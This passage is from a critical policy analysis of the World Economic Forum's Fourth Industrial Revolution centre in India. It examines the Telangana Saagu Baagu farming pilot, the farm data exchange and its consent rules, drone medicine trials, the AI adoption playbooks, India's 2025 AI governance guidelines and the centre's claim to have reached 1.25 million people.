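In July 2023 the state planned to reach 20,000 chilli and groundnut farmers in three districts in the next phase, and 100,000 farmers by 2025, according to Telangana Today's *Saagu Baagu* (2023). By October the target was 500,000 farmers, with five crops in ten districts. Jurgens and Kaushik wrote in January 2024 that the state "expanded" the project to that number in October 2023.

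In October, the Government of Telangana invited companies to apply. Under its terms, it would sign the first partnerships in January 2024, and Krishi Jagran's *Saagu Baagu Project* mentions a technical session for applicants scheduled for 7 February. The state offered no money, but it would provide data, field staff, introductions to farmers' groups and access to a planned sandbox, all on a "best effort" basis. Companies had to find their own funding and accept full liability for their activities under a non-binding agreement. They could charge fees negotiated with farmers' cooperatives and similar groups, and the state could set a ceiling if a company asked for one.

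It made sense for the state to avoid paying for services that farmers might not value. However, the Gates Foundation had funded the pilot, so the pilot had not shown that farmers would pay or that companies could cover their costs from fees. The new terms improved on the pilot in one respect, since applicants were expected to propose a baseline, regular monitoring and a final evaluation.

No published evidence suggests that the expansion came close to its target. The World Economic Forum's page on AI4AI still lists 7,000 farmers using the technology and a goal of 500,000 "by 2025". The Forum's 2025 farming playbook also uses the 7,000 figure, according to Rural Voice's *WEF outlines AI roadmap to modernize India's agriculture*. Some companies may have signed up and served farmers without anyone publishing a total. A change of government in Telangana in December 2023, two months after the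 call for applications, may also have slowed the project. The public evidence supports describing Saagu Baagu only as a pilot with 7,000 farmers, not as a project that reached 500,000.

### Sharing farm data

The data exchange grew out of a wider Forum project, the Data for Common Purpose Initiative, which looks for ways to share data for agreed purposes while protecting the people it describes. Its central idea is that permission should depend on how the data will be used. For example, a farmer might let a university study her soil results but not let a fertiliser company use them for advertising. In August 2021 the centre and Telangana published a white paper on responsible data sharing, and two years later the state launched an exchange based on it, according to the World Economic Forum's *Here's how digital public infrastructure could transform the agriculture landscape* (2023).

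Telangana paid for the Agriculture Data Exchange (ADeX), and the Indian Institute of Science built it by adapting its earlier exchange for city data. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy helped write the rules. The Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution India came up with the project and ran the expert discussions, according to the World Economic Forum briefing. Its role was more substantial than in Saagu Baagu because the design was a large part of ADeX.

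The exchange connects organisations that want data with those that hold it, but does not store the data itself. If a bank wants a farmer's crop records before offering a loan, it searches a catalogue to find which organisation holds them and requests access through the exchange. Because the records are personal, the farmer must first approve that particular use through a consent tool. The exchange then gives the bank a digital pass, the record holder's computer sends the data, and the exchange logs the transaction and any fee. The state offered only non-personal data at first, so the hardest part, getting farmers' consent, did not yet have to work at scale.

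The rules are in a separate document, the Agriculture Data Management Framework. A person, company or public body can request data if it signs an agreement with the provider, and a committee of state officials oversees the system. The draft version, the Government of Telangana's *Agricultural Data Management Policy 2022* (2022), required consent to be free, informed, specific and clear, and about as easy to withdraw as to give. The final framework, from August 2023, added rights to delete data and to move it elsewhere, according to *Release of the Telangana Agriculture Data Management Framework* (2023) by nasscom, the technology industry's association. Nasscom had asked for both. Farmers can also ask for a history of who has received their data, according to Ranjan and Rao's *Agricultural Data Management Framework (ADMF) 2023* (2023).

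Under the draft, a farmer whose data was misused would first complain to an officer at the organisation responsible. The officer had 30 working days to resolve the complaint and could order the organisation to stop or to delete the data, but had no stated power to award compensation. The farmer could then appeal to a government-appointed panel. These remedies would do little for someone who had already lost a loan or an insurance payment because of a leaked or mistaken record. That farmer would have to rely on other law, and India's new data protection act, which the president signed on the day the exchange launched, was not yet in force.

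In *Telangana's Agriculture data management policy* (2022), the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the draft's rules on consent and on limiting data use to a stated purpose. But it objected to vague wording, the lack of a state data protection law and what it called "perverse monetisation incentives". The draft let the committee approve fees for some datasets, which gives data holders a reason to share more. The foundation also noted that the draft set no standard for anonymisation. This is a serious gap because a plot's location, size and crop may be enough for a neighbour or lender to work out whose it is. The final framework defines anonymised data but leaves technical standards to the committee. In *Policy Reviews* (2022), Privacy Mode asked for consent notices in as many regional languages as possible.

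Consent also protects farmers less when they need the loan. The draft used the test in Indian contract law, which rules out coercion and undue influence, but a bank might pass that test even if it declined anyone who refused to share data. An outside regulator could ban such conditions. IT for Change (2025), a non-profit, included a regulator in its proposals for AgriStack, the national farm data system, whereas Telangana gave oversight to officials from departments that hold much of the data.

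In its January 2024 briefing, the Forum said it planned to track how many organisations used the exchange and how it affected farmers, but it gave no figures. *Telangana government prepares to launch India's first state-led AI data exchange* (2025) describes the state's later work on a broader exchange for AI developers, with Japan's aid agency and the Indian Institute of Science as partners. The same institute built both exchanges, so the farm exchange may have helped prepare for the broader one.

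### Medicine from the Sky

The centre's other project with Telangana used drones to carry vaccines and medicines to rural clinics, and had little to do with AI. Unlike the Maharashtra farm survey, it went ahead. The state, the Forum, NITI Aayog and the Apollo hospital group's HealthNet Global launched the trials at Vikarabad, west of Hyderabad, on 11 September 2021. Several drone and delivery companies flew the routes. In August 2022 the project moved to Arunachal Pradesh, a mountainous state in the far north-east, where the company Redwing flew medical supplies from the town of Seppa to Chayang Tajo.

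The government issued India's more liberal drone rules in August 2021, before the Vikarabad launch. The trials are sometimes linked to those rules, but the flights cannot have prompted them, although the planning may have helped. Telangana had already obtained an exemption that spring to test vaccine deliveries beyond the pilot's line of sight. The case for a permanent service is probably stronger in Arunachal Pradesh, where mountain roads are slow, than around Vikarabad, where motorbikes are a practical alternative.

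## State centres, AI adoption playbooks and national guidelines, 2023 to 2026

Telangana, the centre's main partner in farming, data and drones, got its own centre in 2023. The World Economic Forum (2023) announced C4IR Telangana at Davos on 16 January as the second centre in India and the first to specialise in healthcare and life sciences. An older version of the Forum's page on the Mumbai centre dates the launch to February 2023, and BioSpectrum India's *Telangana unveils World Economic Forum's Centre for Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2024) dates the inauguration to 28 February 2024.

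### C4IR Telangana

The new centre works on genomics, personalised medicine and healthcare manufacturing. The Telangana Life Sciences Foundation hosts the centre, whose partners include the drug companies Dr. Reddy's Laboratories, Laurus Labs and Roche. The World Economic Forum gives no budget in its profile of the centre, so it is unclear who pays the staff, though the state government paid for most of a training programme.

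The Mumbai centre has no visible authority over C4IR Telangana. The older page listed C4IR Telangana as an affiliate, but the current page lists only a newer centre in Andhra Pradesh. The Forum's June 2026 impact report lists the Mumbai and Telangana centres as separate members of the network. It doesn't list either as a partner of the other, although it lists the centres in Israel, Malaysia and Serbia as partners of the Mumbai centre. C4IR Telangana's results should therefore not count towards C4IR India's record.

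The training programme prepared students for jobs at companies that do research and manufacturing for other drug makers. C4IR Telangana designed it with those companies and the University of Hyderabad. About 1,500 people applied, 140 got places, and the state paid 85% of the cost. The companies made 105 offers. The World Economic Forum reports a 72% placement rate, although 105 is 75% of 140; perhaps a few students had more than one offer. The offers included internships paying about 15,000 rupees ($180) a month, and the Forum does not say how many were for permanent jobs.

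That is a decent result for a pilot, and 83% of the participants were women. But the programme accepted fewer than one in ten applicants, and candidates that strong might have found work anyway. The Hindu (2024) reported that at the inauguration the state's industries minister, D. Sridhar Babu, spoke of training nearly 50,000 graduates over five to six years and creating more than 10,000 jobs in health technology. The pilot's 140 students are only about 0.3% of that training target.

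C4IR Telangana also helped the state with the bioeconomy part of its Next-Gen Life Sciences Policy 2026–2030, which covers industries that use biological materials and processes. The policy includes faster approvals, larger research incentives and an innovation fund of up to $120 million. The impact report lists $25 billion of investment and 500,000 jobs under the heading "Result", but these are targets, and the fund had not yet started operating.

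Very little of this work concerns AI. The students learned laboratory skills, and the policy work was about biotechnology. However, AI-led drug discovery was a theme of BioAsia 2025, an industry conference that C4IR Telangana co-hosted, and digital health is among the policy's priorities.

The Centre for Energy and Cyber Resilience in Andhra Pradesh, which joined the network in January 2026, also focuses mainly on subjects other than AI. The state government hosts it and wants it to run pilots and consultations on green energy, cybersecurity and workforce training. The impact report covers the centres' work only up to December 2025, so it contains plans for the Andhra Pradesh centre but no results.

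### AI for India 2030

The Mumbai centre returned to national AI policy in January 2024 with AI for India 2030, a programme it runs with the electronics ministry (MeitY), the office of the government's Principal Scientific Adviser and nasscom. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, and Ajay Sood, the Principal Scientific Adviser, co-chair its advisory council. Eleven of the council's 21 members work for companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Infosys. One of the eleven is a chief data scientist at Reliance. Akash Ambani, the chairman of Reliance Jio, calls Reliance "a founding partner of the centre" on the World Economic Forum's older page. No farmers' group or small-business association has a seat on the council.

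On 22 October 2025 Sood launched three of the programme's publications, according to KNN India's *Govt Unveils AI Playbooks Targeting Agriculture, SMEs & Sandbox Ecosystem* (2025). Two were "playbooks", or guides to spreading AI in farming and small businesses, and the third was a white paper on AI sandboxes.

### The farming playbook and the sandbox paper

The World Economic Forum's *Future Farming in India* sets out a scheme with three parts: Enable, Create and Deliver. Roughly, these mean laying groundwork such as better data systems, then building useful products, then getting them to farmers. According to Rural Voice, the Forum wants governments, start-ups and research institutions to do this together instead of launching isolated tools. The four priority uses are crop planning, soil analysis, pest prediction and control, and online marketplaces.

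The Saagu Baagu case study suggests that delivery is the hard part. A foundation paid for delivery in the pilot, but the planned expansion required companies to fund it themselves.

IPP Media's *AI for India 2030*, an article published before the playbooks, describes them as integrating governance guidelines. Any such guidelines would be voluntary, so a farmer's protection still depends on data protection law and on whether her state has rules like those Telangana wrote for its data exchange.

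There is little sign yet that the playbook has been adopted. In June 2026 the World Economic Forum listed turning its farming research into "implementation pilots" as a next step, which suggests use of the playbook was at an early stage at best.

The World Economic Forum's *Shaping the AI Sandbox Ecosystem for the Intelligent Age* (2025) gives people who want to set up an AI sandbox a strategic framework and an operational one for planning, running and governing it. The Forum says it wants sandboxes to speed up innovation while staying inclusive, accountable and in the public interest.

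The protection a sandbox offers depends on its type. In a regulatory sandbox, an official supervises the trial and can stop it. A development sandbox gives a company data and a place to test, and its safety depends on who checks the results. The centre's small-business playbook proposes development sandboxes. MeitY's governance guidelines, which came out a few weeks after the white paper, recommend regulatory sandboxes for high-risk uses, but only as a medium-term step. NITI Aayog had already recommended regulatory sandboxes in 2021, so their inclusion in the guidelines is not evidence that MeitY adopted the Forum's paper.

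### The small-business playbook

India has more than 60 million micro, small and medium-sized businesses, which employ over 230 million people. The World Economic Forum's *Transforming Small Businesses* (2025), which the centre's staff wrote with BCG X, the technology arm of Boston Consulting Group, is a plan for getting them to use AI. It divides the work as follows:

- Governments turn the small-business ministry's planned network of 100 technology centres into places where owners can see AI at work, and offer subsidies or tax breaks.
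- Business owners assess how ready they are, choose one pressing problem and train their workers.
- AI start-ups build cheap, simple tools and test them with groups of small firms.
- Universities and research institutes run training and measure the effects.

The plan works through industrial clusters, which are groups of similar firms in one area. A state official sets up a council for the cluster, and an association of small firms then opens a demonstration centre and a sandbox, where suppliers test products on the firms' real operating data. The next steps are training, an online marketplace for AI tools, help with funding, and publicity for successful early users. The approach is sensible because a textile workshop is more likely to trust a neighbour's results than a salesman's. The playbook's example of shared facilities is a precision engineering centre in Chennai, where firms already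 share 3D printers and testing equipment. The state provided 70% of the capital and the member firms provided the rest.

The safeguards are mostly general principles: public interest and safety come first, products should do no harm, and suppliers should undergo rigorous testing. Companies would regulate themselves except in "the most sensitive areas". The World Economic Forum writes that these principles "must be binding", but none of the ten steps in the cluster plan assigns anyone to enforce them. The suggested measures of success are the numbers of pilots completed and firms reached, so a cluster could score well even if its members lost money on the tools.

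The playbook's example of AI-assisted lending shows where this could go wrong. A lender's software checks a firm's identity, assesses its credit from bank records and other data such as customer reviews, and sets the interest rate. The only human approval in the diagram comes from the borrower's own financial manager. A few malicious reviews could raise a tailor's interest rate without anyone at the lender looking at the case. The Reserve Bank, which regulates lenders, can require explanations and audits, but a cluster council could do little about such a case.

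The economic forecasts also need care. The headline forecast is that AI could be worth $490–685 billion to small businesses, but the same document's much smaller estimate of $23.5 billion by 2030 is more useful. It assumes that a fifth of firms adopt AI and use it to a fifth of its potential, which gives 4% of the midpoint of the headline range (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04).

Even the smaller estimate depends on optimistic assumptions. The World Economic Forum reports that pilots cut costs by 20–30% and appears to apply that range to the whole sector. It puts small firms' operating costs at about 94% of revenue. If a firm cut those costs by 20% without changing its prices, its margin would rise from 6% to about 25%. AI might save that much in a single process, but it is unlikely to do so across an entire business, let alone for most of its competitors. Some of the other evidence comes from the Forum's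 network of advanced factories, which are mostly run by large companies with far better data than a small workshop has.

In the June 2026 impact report, the World Economic Forum wrote that the playbook and a platform called Shift were enabling AI adoption "across clusters", but it did not name the clusters or say how many firms were involved, so the extent of adoption is unclear.

### The India AI Governance Guidelines

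While the centre was working on adoption, MeitY took over writing national principles. It published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025. The guidelines grew out of an advisory group that the government formed in 2023 under the Principal Scientific Adviser. A subcommittee wrote a first draft, and the public sent in more than 2,500 comments. In July 2025, MeitY appointed a committee to finish the guidelines under Balaraman Ravindran, who had also contributed to NITI Aayog's papers.

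The committee based the guidelines on seven "sutras", a Sanskrit word for short guiding rules:

1. Trust is the foundation. Without it, people will not use AI widely.
2. People first. Humans should keep final control as far as possible.
3. Innovation over restraint. Other things being equal, responsible innovation comes before caution.
4. Fairness and equity. AI should not discriminate, least of all against marginalised groups.
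5. Accountability. Responsibility depends on a company's function, the risk, and whether it took due care.
6. Understandable by design. Users and regulators get explanations they can follow, where that is technically feasible.
7. Safety, resilience and sustainability. Systems should withstand shocks and use resources efficiently.

The committee decided that India did not need a separate AI law for now. It preferred to apply existing laws, amend them where they fell short, and encourage voluntary measures, some of which could later become compulsory. Regulators for fields such as banking and telecoms would continue to handle enforcement.

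Three bodies would support them. An AI Governance Group of ministries, regulators and advisers, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, would coordinate policy. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise the group. The existing AI Safety Institute would test systems, study risks and draft standards. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government explainer, still listed the first two as recommendations.

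### How the guidelines differ from the 2021 papers

The sutras overlap a good deal with NITI Aayog's seven principles from 2021, which also covered safety, fairness, transparency and accountability. The clearest change is "innovation over restraint", which has no equivalent among the earlier principles. Environmental sustainability is also new. Privacy had its own principle in 2021 but is not one of the sutras, though this may matter less because the committee relies on the data protection law India passed in 2023.

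NITI Aayog derived its principles from the constitution, whereas Ravindran's committee adapted its sutras from a Reserve Bank committee's August 2025 report on AI in finance. The constitutional argument gave citizens a stronger basis for objecting to a government system, but the sutras are easier to apply to private companies, which are now the main suppliers of AI.

NITI Aayog's proposed Council for Ethics and Technology would have been independent, with seats for industry and civil society. The AI Governance Group would consist of officials and regulators, and the expertise listed for its advisory committee includes law, engineering and national security but not civil society. The new group is probably more powerful, because its members run ministries and can act on what they agree, but it leaves less room for outsiders to object. Like the 2021 papers, the guidelines do not specify which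 uses are high-risk, and they list a framework for classifying risks as future work.

### Did the centre influence the guidelines?

The drafting committee had 11 members, none of them from the centre, but five had a role in AI for India 2030. Ravindran, Abhishek Singh of MeitY, Debjani Ghosh and Sharad Sharma sat on its advisory council, and Kavita Bhatia of MeitY was one of its hosts. Krishnan and Sood, who chair the council, wrote the foreword and preface to the guidelines.

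So the centre had access to the people who wrote national policy, which has some value for an organisation without power of its own. This access does not show that the centre changed what they wrote. Any Indian programme on AI policy would want to invite these people, and several of them were already working on the subject for the government. The officials could just as easily have influenced the centre.

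The texts don't show whether the centre influenced the guidelines either. The small-business playbook and the guidelines both favour voluntary measures, with stricter rules for sensitive uses, but NITI Aayog's 2021 paper did too, and many governments have taken a similar approach. Showing influence would require a comment from the centre and a later, matching change in the draft.

### The 1.25 million people

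The centre's largest claim about its own results is that it has reached 1.25 million people. In the summary of its January 2025 report, *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR) India* (2025), the World Economic Forum wrote that the centre had "directly impacted" that many citizens. The older web page said it had "improved the lives of" the same number, and by June 2026 the Forum was saying that the centre's initiatives had "reached" more than 1.25 million. These claims are quite different, because a farmer who gets one text message has been reached, but her life may be no better.

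The Forum does not explain in any of these places how it counted. For a drone delivery, for example, it could have counted the patients who got the medicine or everyone who lives near the clinic, and the second number might be a hundred times larger. It is also unclear whether someone who took part in two projects counts twice.

The numbers for individual projects are far below the total of 1.25 million farmers. Saagu Baagu enrolled about 7,000, or 0.6%. Daily Excelsior's *WEF says AI, robotics, nanotech to transform agriculture* reported that the farming programme had "unlocked commitments" to provide digital technology to more than 895,000 farmers since 2021. These were promises from companies and governments, and the article does not say how many farmers had received anything. Nobody has publicly linked the promises to the 1.25 million, but if the Forum included them, those farmers would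 make up over 70% of the total.

The figure also hardly changed between six years, when it was 1.25 million, and seven, when it was "more than 1.25 million", so either the centre reached few new people or nobody updated the count. The World Economic Forum wants to reach 10 million. At the average pace of the first six years, about 208,000 people a year, reaching the remaining 8.75 million would take 42 years.

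The forecast for small businesses is even less firm. The World Economic Forum has an "ambition" of supporting 1 million jobs and adding $10 billion to India's GDP by 2028, but supporting a job is not the same as creating one. Small businesses employ more than 230 million people, so the jobs target would be easy to meet if the Forum counted everyone at a firm that tries an AI tool, and very hard if it counted only new jobs that would not exist otherwise.

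### From governing AI to promoting it?

In 2020 and 2021 the centre was helping NITI Aayog decide what limits AI should have, and by 2025 it was writing guides on how to get more people to use AI. It is fair to ask whether the centre has given up governance work to promote AI, especially when so many of its advisers work for companies that sell it.

The change is real but easy to exaggerate. The centre promoted technology from the start. Its first plans, in 2018, were for drones, blockchain and wider access to data, and Saagu Baagu was also an adoption project. Its work on safeguards continued after 2021, with the rules for Telangana's farm data and then the sandbox paper. There was also less need for the Forum to help write national principles once MeitY had its own committee and a safety institute.

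The centre holds that adoption and safeguards belong together, and it describes its aim as "responsible adoption". This position has some merit, because developers find many faults only when real users try a product, and a shopkeeper who has lost money on a bad tool will not buy another. Slow adoption also does harm if a tool would have detected a crop disease or helped a small firm get a cheaper loan.

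The argument works less well when the two aims conflict. Suppose a credit tool raises lending in a cluster by a fifth but wrongly rejects women-owned firms. Someone has to be able to withdraw it despite the overall rise in lending. Under the small-business playbook, the same association would run the sandbox, lead the marketplace and help choose the success stories, so it would have a strong incentive to keep the tool. The centre could fix this fairly cheaply by having a university or the AI Safety Institute do the testing, and by counting withdrawn products and complaints as well as firms reached.
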